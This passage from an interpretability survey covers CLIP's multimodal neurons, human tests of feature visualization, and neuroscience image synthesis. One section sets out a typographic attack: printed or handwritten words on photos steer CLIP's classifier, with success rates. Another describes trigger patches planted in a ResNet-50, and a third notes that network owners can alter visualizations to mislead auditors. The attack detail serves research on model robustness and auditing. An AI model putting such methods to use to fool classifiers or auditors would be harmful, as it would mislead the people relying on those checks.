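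CLIP's neurons therefore resemble the human cells in what they respond to, but not in their function. The human cells were in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and damage to parts of it generally doesn't impair people's ability to perceive images. CLIP's neurons are in the layer just before the image vector, and classification depends directly on that layer. Some human cells also respond to spoken names, as *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes for Oprah Winfrey, while CLIP has no sound input.

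*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) found that networks trained on more than one kind of input matched activity in the human hippocampus better than networks trained on images alone. But brain scans can't distinguish individual cells, so the result is evidence that whole patterns of activity are similar, but doesn't tell us whether single neurons are.

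### When a written label overrides the picture

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on a photograph of something else should push the network towards the wrong answer. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a text eight times, always in the same positions, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the results with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, and counted a success only if the intended class became the top answer and had not been the top answer before. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results, among others:

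| Text on the photograph | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without any text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the photographs. Covering part of an object could make it fail, but would be unlikely to produce "piggy bank" in a third of cases. Handwritten labels on real objects also fooled the classifier, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

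The researchers got the idea for three of these texts from the neurons. For example, they had seen one neuron respond to both piggy banks and "$$$". They found "shark" by searching through class names. The general idea also came partly from Radford, who proposed the attacks after noticing that CLIP used text in images to classify them.

The attack is good evidence that written words affect the classification, and "meow" and "$$$" show that the effect isn't limited to class names. But the attack doesn't show that multimodal neurons cause the errors, because a network with separate neurons for words and objects could make the same mistakes if both kinds contributed to the same class. Switching off the neuron for piggy banks and repeating the test would help to show whether multimodal neurons are responsible.

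### Whether words and pictures share a representation

In people, a written word interferes more with naming a picture if the two are close in meaning. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP shows the same effect. They put 150 different words on photographs and recorded whether CLIP's top label changed. The label changed for 93% of the images when the possible answers were broad categories that included the word. It changed for 28% to 41% when the word was broader or more specific than the answers.

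The words that changed the label were no closer in meaning to the original label than the words that didn't change it. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image network represents written words separately from pictures. This is a serious objection to the idea that the whole network treats a word and a picture as the same thing. It doesn't rule out a few neurons that respond to both, especially since the main experiments used a vision transformer version of CLIP, not a convolutional one.

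Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence of both a link and a separation between written words and their meanings, also in a transformer version of CLIP. They matched photographs with pictures of class names using only the image network, which gave the right name for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% by chance. The network therefore links some words to what they mean. It could also match pictures of nonsense strings to the same strings entered as text in the text network, which does not require linking them to a meaning.

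They then learned a projection of CLIP's vectors that discards information about spelling. On photographs with a word printed over them, the projection raised classification accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6%, while accuracy at matching the photographs to the printed words fell from 62.6% to 0.2% for real words. However, classification accuracy on photographs without added text also fell, from 56.7% to 50.4%.

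Later studies located much of this processing in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) identified heads in the second half of the network that attend mainly to text. Switching off at most a tenth of all heads improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on a set of photographs with incorrect written labels, and lowered it by less than one point on the same set without the labels.

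In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) learned sparse features separately for each attention head. In many heads, nearly all the features were of one kind, responding either to similar objects or to images that shared little except similar text. Reducing the text heads' attention to the image improved accuracy on mislabelled photographs by up to 46.9%. These experiments suggest that transformer versions of CLIP process text and objects largely in different places. Later neurons could still combine the two, so the results are compatible with neurons like the one for Spider-Man.

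### Splitting a neuron by where its output goes

In CLIP's convolutional versions, attention heads appear only in the final pooling step, where each head gives every neuron its own set of weights. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore studies neuron-head pairs in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. Reducing each pair's contribution to a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, while doing the same for each whole neuron lowered it to 66.9%.

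One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was greatest for clothing with butterflies on it. A single name for a neuron may therefore not describe all its contributions to the output. Many neuron-head pairs also remain polysemantic.

Researchers have since used the term "multimodal neuron" in other senses. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), it means a neuron in a language model that responds to features of an image and adds related words to the model's next-word prediction. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for neurons that respond to the same concept in image input and in ordinary text input. Neither definition requires the neuron to recognize a written word in a picture, as neuron 244 does.

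## Whether the images help people predict a unit

A person can confidently name a unit without knowing how it will respond to a new image. Researchers can test this by showing someone an explanation of the unit and asking them to predict its response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. If people predict correctly 50% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, its utility is 30 percentage points.

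### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on a network's hidden channels. The test used InceptionV1 and the 2017 recipe for optimized images. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, either all optimized or all photographs from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also activates the channel strongly. The researchers took these two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range to measure the best performance that the reference images allow.

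The ten participants in the first experiment were 82% accurate with optimized images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. The optimized images helped a lot, but the photographs, included as a simple baseline, helped more. When people answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Channels chosen for their readable images were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones.

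A second experiment, with 23 people, compared laypeople with experts, who were familiar with feature visualization or at least with convolutional networks. The experts did no better than the laypeople, and both groups did better with photographs than with optimized images. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit of expertise. The experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for an optimized image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for optimized images.

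Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimized images were. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials, they were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph. Some participants may have relied on something other than an understanding of the channel.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim that optimized images show what causes a response, by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with part of the picture covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed one square where it produced the lowest activation and the other where it produced the highest. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activates the channel more. Someone who has learned that a channel responds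 to a dog's eye rather than the whole face should choose the copy in which the eye is visible.

Each of five conditions had 50 crowd workers, and each worker completed 18 trials. The study's two first authors served as experts and completed every trial.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
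| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The study's abstract gives 68% for crowd workers with optimized images.)

Every kind of reference image improved the crowd workers' results by six or seven points, with no significant difference between kinds. The margins of error were about four points for optimized images and three for photographs, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of up to about five points for either. An advantage that small would be disappointing for optimized images, which are meant to show what causes a unit to respond.

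People scored 60% without reference images because the photograph contains clues. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated what some simple strategies would score. Choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63%, as does choosing the one whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. A strategy based on a model of where people look gives 61%. Choosing the copy whose square is farther from the centre gives 49%. The reference images thus added only about four points to what a person could achieve by ignoring the channel.

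Participants' choices partly matched these strategies. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance. Among people who saw photographs, kappa was 0.40 with the strategy based on where people look and 0.33 with one another. Agreement was lower among people who saw optimized images, at 0.27 with that strategy and 0.14 with one another.

The experts had designed the task and scored about the same as the crowd workers, so confusion or carelessness probably didn't hold the crowd workers back. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two squares had similar effects on the channel. In such trials, even a good understanding of the channel may not be enough to answer correctly.

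### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the task with two different photographs to test whether units are easier to predict in larger and more accurate networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

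With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to predict than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Photographs also helped more than optimized images for every network, so the first study's result was not limited to GoogLeNet. However, researchers had developed the method for making optimized images mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but did not revisit the rest of the method, so the optimized images for newer networks may have been worse than necessary. Optimized images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but still far less than photographs did.

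The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimized images. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions. An accuracy of 80% in the easy version therefore shows that people can recognize a unit's most extreme photographs, which is a small part of predicting its behaviour.

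### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Klindt and colleagues had used an automatic judge in 2023, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a Machine Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. The probability of a correct choice in one trial is

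p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating reference images. The function s gives the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images, σ turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the judge is. The score is the average of p over 20 trials.

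Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, which are 0.3 apart. With α = 6, p is σ(6 × 0.3), or about 86%.

The score's correlation with human accuracy on single units was 0.80, close to the limit of 0.82 that the researchers estimated from the noise in the human data. For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98 with photographs as references and 0.95 with optimized images. The researchers used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. In tests with 236 people, the units picked as easy were easier to predict than random ones, and the units picked as hard were harder.

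Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the predictability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less predictable units (a correlation of −0.54). In a ResNet-50, the score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. It rose steeply in the first epoch and then declined. The researchers warn that designers who optimize for the score could produce networks that score well but are still hard for people to understand.

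### Right answers by elimination

Participants can also find the right photograph by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references and one of the test photographs all show monkeys, the other test photograph is probably the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to prevent this by taking the weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They report that this only partly worked.

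Their main purpose was to compare single neurons with directions learned by non-negative matrix factorization. With this control in place, people were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for neurons in a ResNet-50, and 81.5% and 77.1% in VGG-16. This is direct evidence from people that well-chosen directions are easier to predict than neurons. Results on the automated score were more mixed for sparse autoencoders, which raised it from 0.85 to as much as 0.92 in one layer of a ResNet-50 but brought no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91.

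Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how accurately people can predict a unit by elimination alone. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 had seemed easier to predict in the 2023 study, at 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline.

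The automated score has the same weakness. If q⁺ and q⁻ both have a similarity of 0.3 to the strong references, those references don't help to choose between them. But if their similarities to the weak references are 0.2 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1 and −0.2, and p is again 86%.

Elimination may have widened the gap between photographs and optimized images, because a test photograph is probably easier to match to another photograph than to an optimized image. But it can't explain the whole gap, because in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants also did better with photographs when they saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

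The 2026 study replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants saw an optimized image for a feature, made with the fixed-magnitude method of Fel and colleagues, together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained with ImageNet labels and 71 for DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed with one another the least. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test, and the greater confidence that photographs gave people in the first study is little further evidence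 in favor of photographs.

### Replies in defence of optimized images

One objection is that the tests favour photographs because the test images are photographs from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations should account for how units behave on natural images, which is a good reason to care about the result but does not remove the advantage. The experiment with covered patches comes closer to removing it, because the two options are copies of one photograph and resemble the references about equally. In that experiment, neither the photographs nor the optimized images had a lead. Optimized images might still be more useful for predicting responses to drawings or other unusual inputs, which the experiments of 2020, 2021 and 2023 did not include.

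Practitioners usually look at both kinds of image together. In the mixed condition of the 2021 experiment, the combination was no better than either kind alone, for crowd workers or experts. But crowd workers spent about eight seconds on each mixed trial, and the experiment did not measure how well researchers do when they study the images, form a guess and check it on new ones.

The most important reply is that predicting strong responses is only one use of these images. One such picture gave researchers the idea of adding noodle patches to photographs of frying pans, which made the network label them "woks". A prediction task does not measure this use. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested a related use, finding faults. They trained 12 faults into a ResNet-50. For example, a smiley-face patch made the network classify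 any photograph as "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene often made it choose "cicada". They then measured how well synthesized images helped people identify these triggers.

In Casper and colleagues' tests, images made with the Fourier method from the 2017 recipe did not help people identify triggers, and no single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The best existing tool used an image generator to optimize patches that change the network's answer. These results provide some support for synthesizing images to find faults, but not for using the standard optimized images. Synthesized images should have an advantage in this task because photographs can't show a trigger that is missing from the dataset.

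## Whether an extreme image can explain ordinary behaviour

An optimized image shows a unit at its most active, but nearly all the photographs a network receives excite the unit much less. To get from the image to a statement about what the unit does, a researcher has to reason roughly like this:

1. This image excites the unit more than any other.
2. The unit handles ordinary images in the same way as this one.
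3. So the image shows what the unit detects.

Erhan and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the input pattern that most strongly activates a unit "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

The claim that the image excites the unit most is only roughly true, because the search can stop at a local maximum and a regularizer steers it away from the noisiest images. It is easy to check that the image excites the unit more than photographs do by running them all through the network. The claim that the image explains how the unit responds to ordinary images is harder to check, because the search didn't cover them.

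### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, designed a test of that claim. If an image optimized for the "cat" logit shows what makes a network recognize cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats on the way to that logit. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit has a known class:

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random. Make ten images for each with the 2017 recipe, and collect photographs that the network classifies correctly.
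2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. For a pair of images, compute the rank correlation between their activations in a layer. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
4. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimized image of its class.
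5. Rescale the results so that 0 is the average for different classes and 1 is the average for the same class.

Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between photographs and optimized images. The rescaled similarity is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

The similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, then rose. In many of the earlier layers, an optimized image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that an image meant to explain ordinary processing should match photographs in the layers that respond to complex features and parts of objects. The later rise is weak evidence that the optimized images can explain ordinary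 processing, because the search had raised the class logit, so the layers just before it had to respond in roughly the right way whatever happened earlier.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as optimized images by recomputing the two reference points with other photographs. One set, ImageNet-V2, has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers. The other, NINCO, contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same class from either set were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result. Optimized images may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO, but that would do little to support the inference, because the search would then end far from the images it is supposed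 to explain.

The positions of features may explain part of the result, because the comparison treats the same channel at two positions separately. Photographs of one class often have the object near the middle, whereas optimized images tend to repeat a feature throughout. A fur channel could respond strongly to both and still lower the correlation because the fur is in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position affects the result.

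Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. An image of cows on grass could pass it even if the unit responds only to the grass.

A network's owner can also change what its feature visualizations show while barely changing how it behaves on ordinary images, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualizations.

### What a function's extremes leave open

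A better search might produce images that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search could not guarantee that its images predict how a unit behaves on other inputs.

Suppose two units each take a single number x between 0 and 1 as input, and one has activation x while the other has activation x^(1/10). Both activations are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so a perfect visualization gives identical results for both units. But at x = 0.1, the first unit's activation is 0.1 and the second's is about 0.79. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which value to expect.

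The theorem applies even if the person making the prediction has the images with the highest and lowest activations, knows both values, and may use any rule to predict the unit's activation on all other images. One simple rule is to always predict the midpoint of the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every rule, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

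The proof uses pairs of functions like these:

| Function | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One function stays at its minimum until halfway and then rises, while the other rises immediately, reaches its maximum at halfway and stays there. Any prediction for x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing the extremes is therefore not enough to tell whether the activation at that point is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Giving the flat parts a tiny slope makes each extreme unique and barely changes the numbers. A network can compute either function with a single ReLU.

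Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What is known about the function | Whether the extremes guarantee a good prediction |
|---|---|
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes, exactly |
| It can't change faster than a known limit | Only whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and only if the limit is low |
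| It is linear with several inputs | No |
| It is convex, always rising or always falling, or made of linear pieces | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No |

The proof doesn't apply to straight lines, because two points determine a line. A limit on slope can also determine the function. If a function goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope can't exceed 1, it must be the straight line between those points. If the slope can reach 2, both functions in the proof are possible again.

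Even for a linear function of several inputs, the images that give its minimum and maximum may not determine its value on other images. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The limits on the pixel values cause this problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make linear units predictable, since a penalty on the size of the image can make the optimal image proportional to the unit's weights.

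The theorem gives no reason to prefer dataset examples, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even close to those points. The photographs that activate a unit most would pass the layer-by-layer check only because they are photographs.

### How often the worst case happens

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it proves only that a misleading function exists, not that training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple, so training could plausibly find them. That is true, but training on photographs doesn't necessarily favour functions that are easy to write down, and they leave this as an open problem.

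When people used optimized images to predict which of two photographs excites a unit, their accuracy was well above chance for extreme photographs and close to chance for less extreme ones. These results are consistent with both sides of the argument. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images can work for some units and fail for others. Nobody has a method for knowing in advance which units it will work for.

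If the theory is a useful guide to practice, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier for people to predict. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which they had human prediction scores. They started from photographs that excite a unit strongly, raised the activation further over 512 steps and measured how much the gradient, which is constant for a linear unit, turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less over the first steps were easier to predict, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and predictability. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of linearity, how far the optimization path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

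The layer-by-layer check is also narrower than the conclusion drawn from it, that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. It covers one method, one network and images for ten class logits. Most of the pictures in the Distill essays show hidden channels, which are closer to the pixels, so there are fewer layers where the processing of an optimized image can differ from that of natural images. These pictures might well fail the check too, but it would have to be run to find out. A hidden channel has no class from which to draw comparison photographs, but its own dataset examples could be used instead.

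Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. This is reasonable, because testing a guess on photographs limits the harm a misleading image can do.

### Showing the images to animals

Neuroscientists have synthesized images for real neurons and then shown them to the animals. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with the primary visual cortex of mice, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They recorded the responses of thousands of neurons to about 5,000 photographs and trained a convolutional network to predict them. Overnight, they used gradient ascent on this model to synthesize an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days they showed these images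 to the same neurons, along with others for comparison:

| Compared with | Neurons that responded more to the synthesized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model (five mice) | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch (one mouse) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same area (one mouse) | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
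| The same photograph, uncropped (one mouse) | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

Many of the synthesized images had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, rather than just the edges and stripes that textbooks say neurons at this stage detect. The cropped photographs that excited a neuron most closely resembled its synthesized image, so these features also occur in natural scenes.

These results are strong evidence that the images excite the neurons, but weaker evidence that they explain the neurons' everyday responses. In the model, only 1.6% of the cropped photographs excited a neuron more than half as much as its synthesized image did. Walker and colleagues also used each synthesized image as a linear filter, scoring photographs by how well they matched it. The linear model's image gave better predictions this way, even though it usually excited the neuron less. So the image that excites a neuron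 most is not necessarily the best template for its ordinary behaviour.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) worked without a model of the neuron, recording directly from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. This is a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to things such as faces. The researchers made images by feeding codes to a generator like that of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues. In each round, they showed the monkey 40 images, kept the codes for the ten that excited the neuron most, and made 30 new codes by mixing and altering the existing ones. After up to 250 rounds, the neuron's response to the synthesized images had risen in 45 of 46 experiments. Responses to the best synthesized image and the best natural image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the response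 to the synthesized image was stronger.

Ponce and colleagues then tested whether the evolved images predict responses to ordinary photographs. For each neuron, they used AlexNet's activations to pick the ten photographs most similar to its evolved image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar. The more similar photographs tended to excite the neuron more. This directly supports reasoning from the extreme image to ordinary ones, and the photographs weren't chosen for how strongly they excited the neuron. But the three groups were far apart in similarity, and the test covered neurons in only three monkeys. It shows that large differences in similarity to the evolved image roughly predict a neuron's responses, but not that the image can predict how the neuron ranks photographs that are about equally similar to it.

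Another of their experiments suggests that neurons behave differently at the extremes. The researchers moved, resized and rotated three natural and three evolved images and checked whether a neuron's responses still ranked them in the same order. The order changed less for the natural images. Someone who used only the evolved images would have underestimated how well these neurons tolerate such changes in natural images.

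In a third experiment, published in 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a computer model of the visual cortex to design images that controlled single neurons and groups of neurons in animals (Trafton, 2019, *Putting vision models to the test*). *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, reports that the neurons' responses in such experiments matched the predicted firing rates.

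A later analysis was less favourable. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, studied recordings from V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, in three macaques. The animals had seen synthesized patterns and natural-looking scenes of objects placed on photographic backgrounds. Ren and Bashivan fitted a weighted sum of a ResNet-50's activations to each recording site's responses to the scenes. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.6 at 85% of sites for new scenes, but at only 38% for the synthesized patterns. When they fitted the weights to the synthesized patterns instead, predictions improved for such patterns but hardly worked at all for the scenes.

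This is the strongest neuroscientific evidence against using neurons' responses to synthetic images as a guide to their responses to ordinary ones. But the problem may lie in the ResNet rather than in the neurons. If the ResNet processes synthetic images along unusual paths, as Geirhos and colleagues found for InceptionV1, weights fitted to one kind of image will fail on the other even if the neuron processes both in the same way.

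More recently, DiCarlo and colleagues (2025) altered natural images shown to macaques instead of synthesizing new ones. The alterations strongly changed activity at the targeted sites in the inferior temporal cortex, in quantitative agreement with the model's predictions. A small change to a natural image tests how a neuron responds to similar images, so this result is better evidence about ordinary vision than a response to an extreme pattern.

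The image that most activates a neuron may also fail to show what suppresses it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found that many V4 neurons have coherent least-activating images as well as most-activating ones. Particular contours, colours and textures consistently suppressed these neurons. If such a neuron responds weakly to an ordinary photograph, its preferred feature may be missing or a suppressing feature may be present, and the most-activating image can't show which.

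### Images for a model of the human brain

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a network that predicts brain-scan measurements of activity across the human cortex from the features that a video network computes. They optimized still images for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each. The images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for a motion area had streaks like motion blur. Those for a region that responds to scenes showed parallel lines that didn't look like scenes.

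Bladon and Bent did not use a generator, so the faces can't have come from one that had learned what faces look like. The predicted activity was far outside what ordinary pictures produced:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph, though Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph. A colour version scored 0.343 but had a layer of fine texture over the face, which they attribute to the search exploiting quirks of the model. Selectivity was also imperfect, since the image optimized for the visual area V3 produced more predicted activity in neighbouring V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

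The image with the highest activation was not always the clearest. For the face area, the most recognizable face did not have the highest predicted activity. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend comparing several results to choose representative images, rather than taking the one with the highest score.

This advice produces better illustrations, but it makes the image weaker evidence of what the region detects. An image chosen because it looks like a face is not simply the one that excites the region most, and it can't be independent evidence that the region detects faces. The facial features in all five results are better evidence, because they don't depend on that choice. But they are evidence only about the model, because Bladon and Bent did not show the images to people or record anyone's brain activity.

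## From pictures of features to circuits

Even an accurate picture of what excites a unit doesn't show how the network computes the unit's response. The weights determine that computation, and a researcher can read every one of them. But the 25 numbers that link a channel in one layer to a channel in the next through a 5×5 filter mean little to someone who doesn't know what the two channels detect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has to invent names for the values the program stores. They describe feature visualizations as "automatic variable names for neurons".

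In March 2020, Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of short articles, with the essay *Zoom In*. The plan was to study InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time and work out what each one does and how it connects to the others.

### Three claims

Olah and colleagues modelled the essay's claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. One of Schwann's, that cells form the way crystals do, was wrong, and Olah and colleagues accepted that one of theirs might be too:

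- Features are the basic units of a neural network. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks (universality).

Earlier visualization work mainly supported the claim about features but did not settle it, as the disputes over single neurons and class selectivity show. That work gave only hints of universality. The first layers of most image networks contain similar edge filters, and researchers had found strongly correlated neurons in separately trained networks. But Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would also correlate, even though they detect different features. They call their own evidence for universality "anecdotal".

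The claim about circuits was the new one. People had often printed first-layer weights, but Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier work that found meaningful algorithms in the weights between hidden layers.

### Seven arguments about ten neurons

The essay's most thorough example is a family of ten neurons in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in its own range of orientations. Curves are only a small step up from edges, which almost everyone agrees that networks detect, and they are easy to draw. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

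| Evidence | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimization reliably produces curves | Curves only accompany the real cause |
| Dataset examples | The strongest photographs contain curves, and weaker ones contain flawed curves | The neuron does something else on real images |
| Synthetic stimuli | Drawn curves excite the neuron, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | The neuron needs a particular object or texture |
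| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron's response fades and the next one's grows | The ten neurons detect different things that look alike in pictures |
| Construction | Earlier line and curve detectors supply the main input | The neuron has another major cause that no test image contained |
| Use | Detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature take input from the neuron | Later layers treat the neuron as a sign of something else |
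| Handwritten replacement | Neurons with weights set by hand respond similarly | The explanation leaves out something essential |

An optimized image supplies only the first row. *Curve Detectors* asks whether such an image represents a neuron's ordinary behaviour, and recommends looking at how the neuron responds to the dataset. The neuron it studies most closely, 3b:379, is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so these photographs alone might suggest that it detects clocks.

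Drawings remove that ambiguity. A plain drawn curve, which contains no clock, can raise 3b:379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Neuroscientists had long used drawn shapes in this way, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* had already tested single units of an artificial network with a set of 362 shapes from monkey experiments. Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius can shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the drawings exposed and the optimized images had not.

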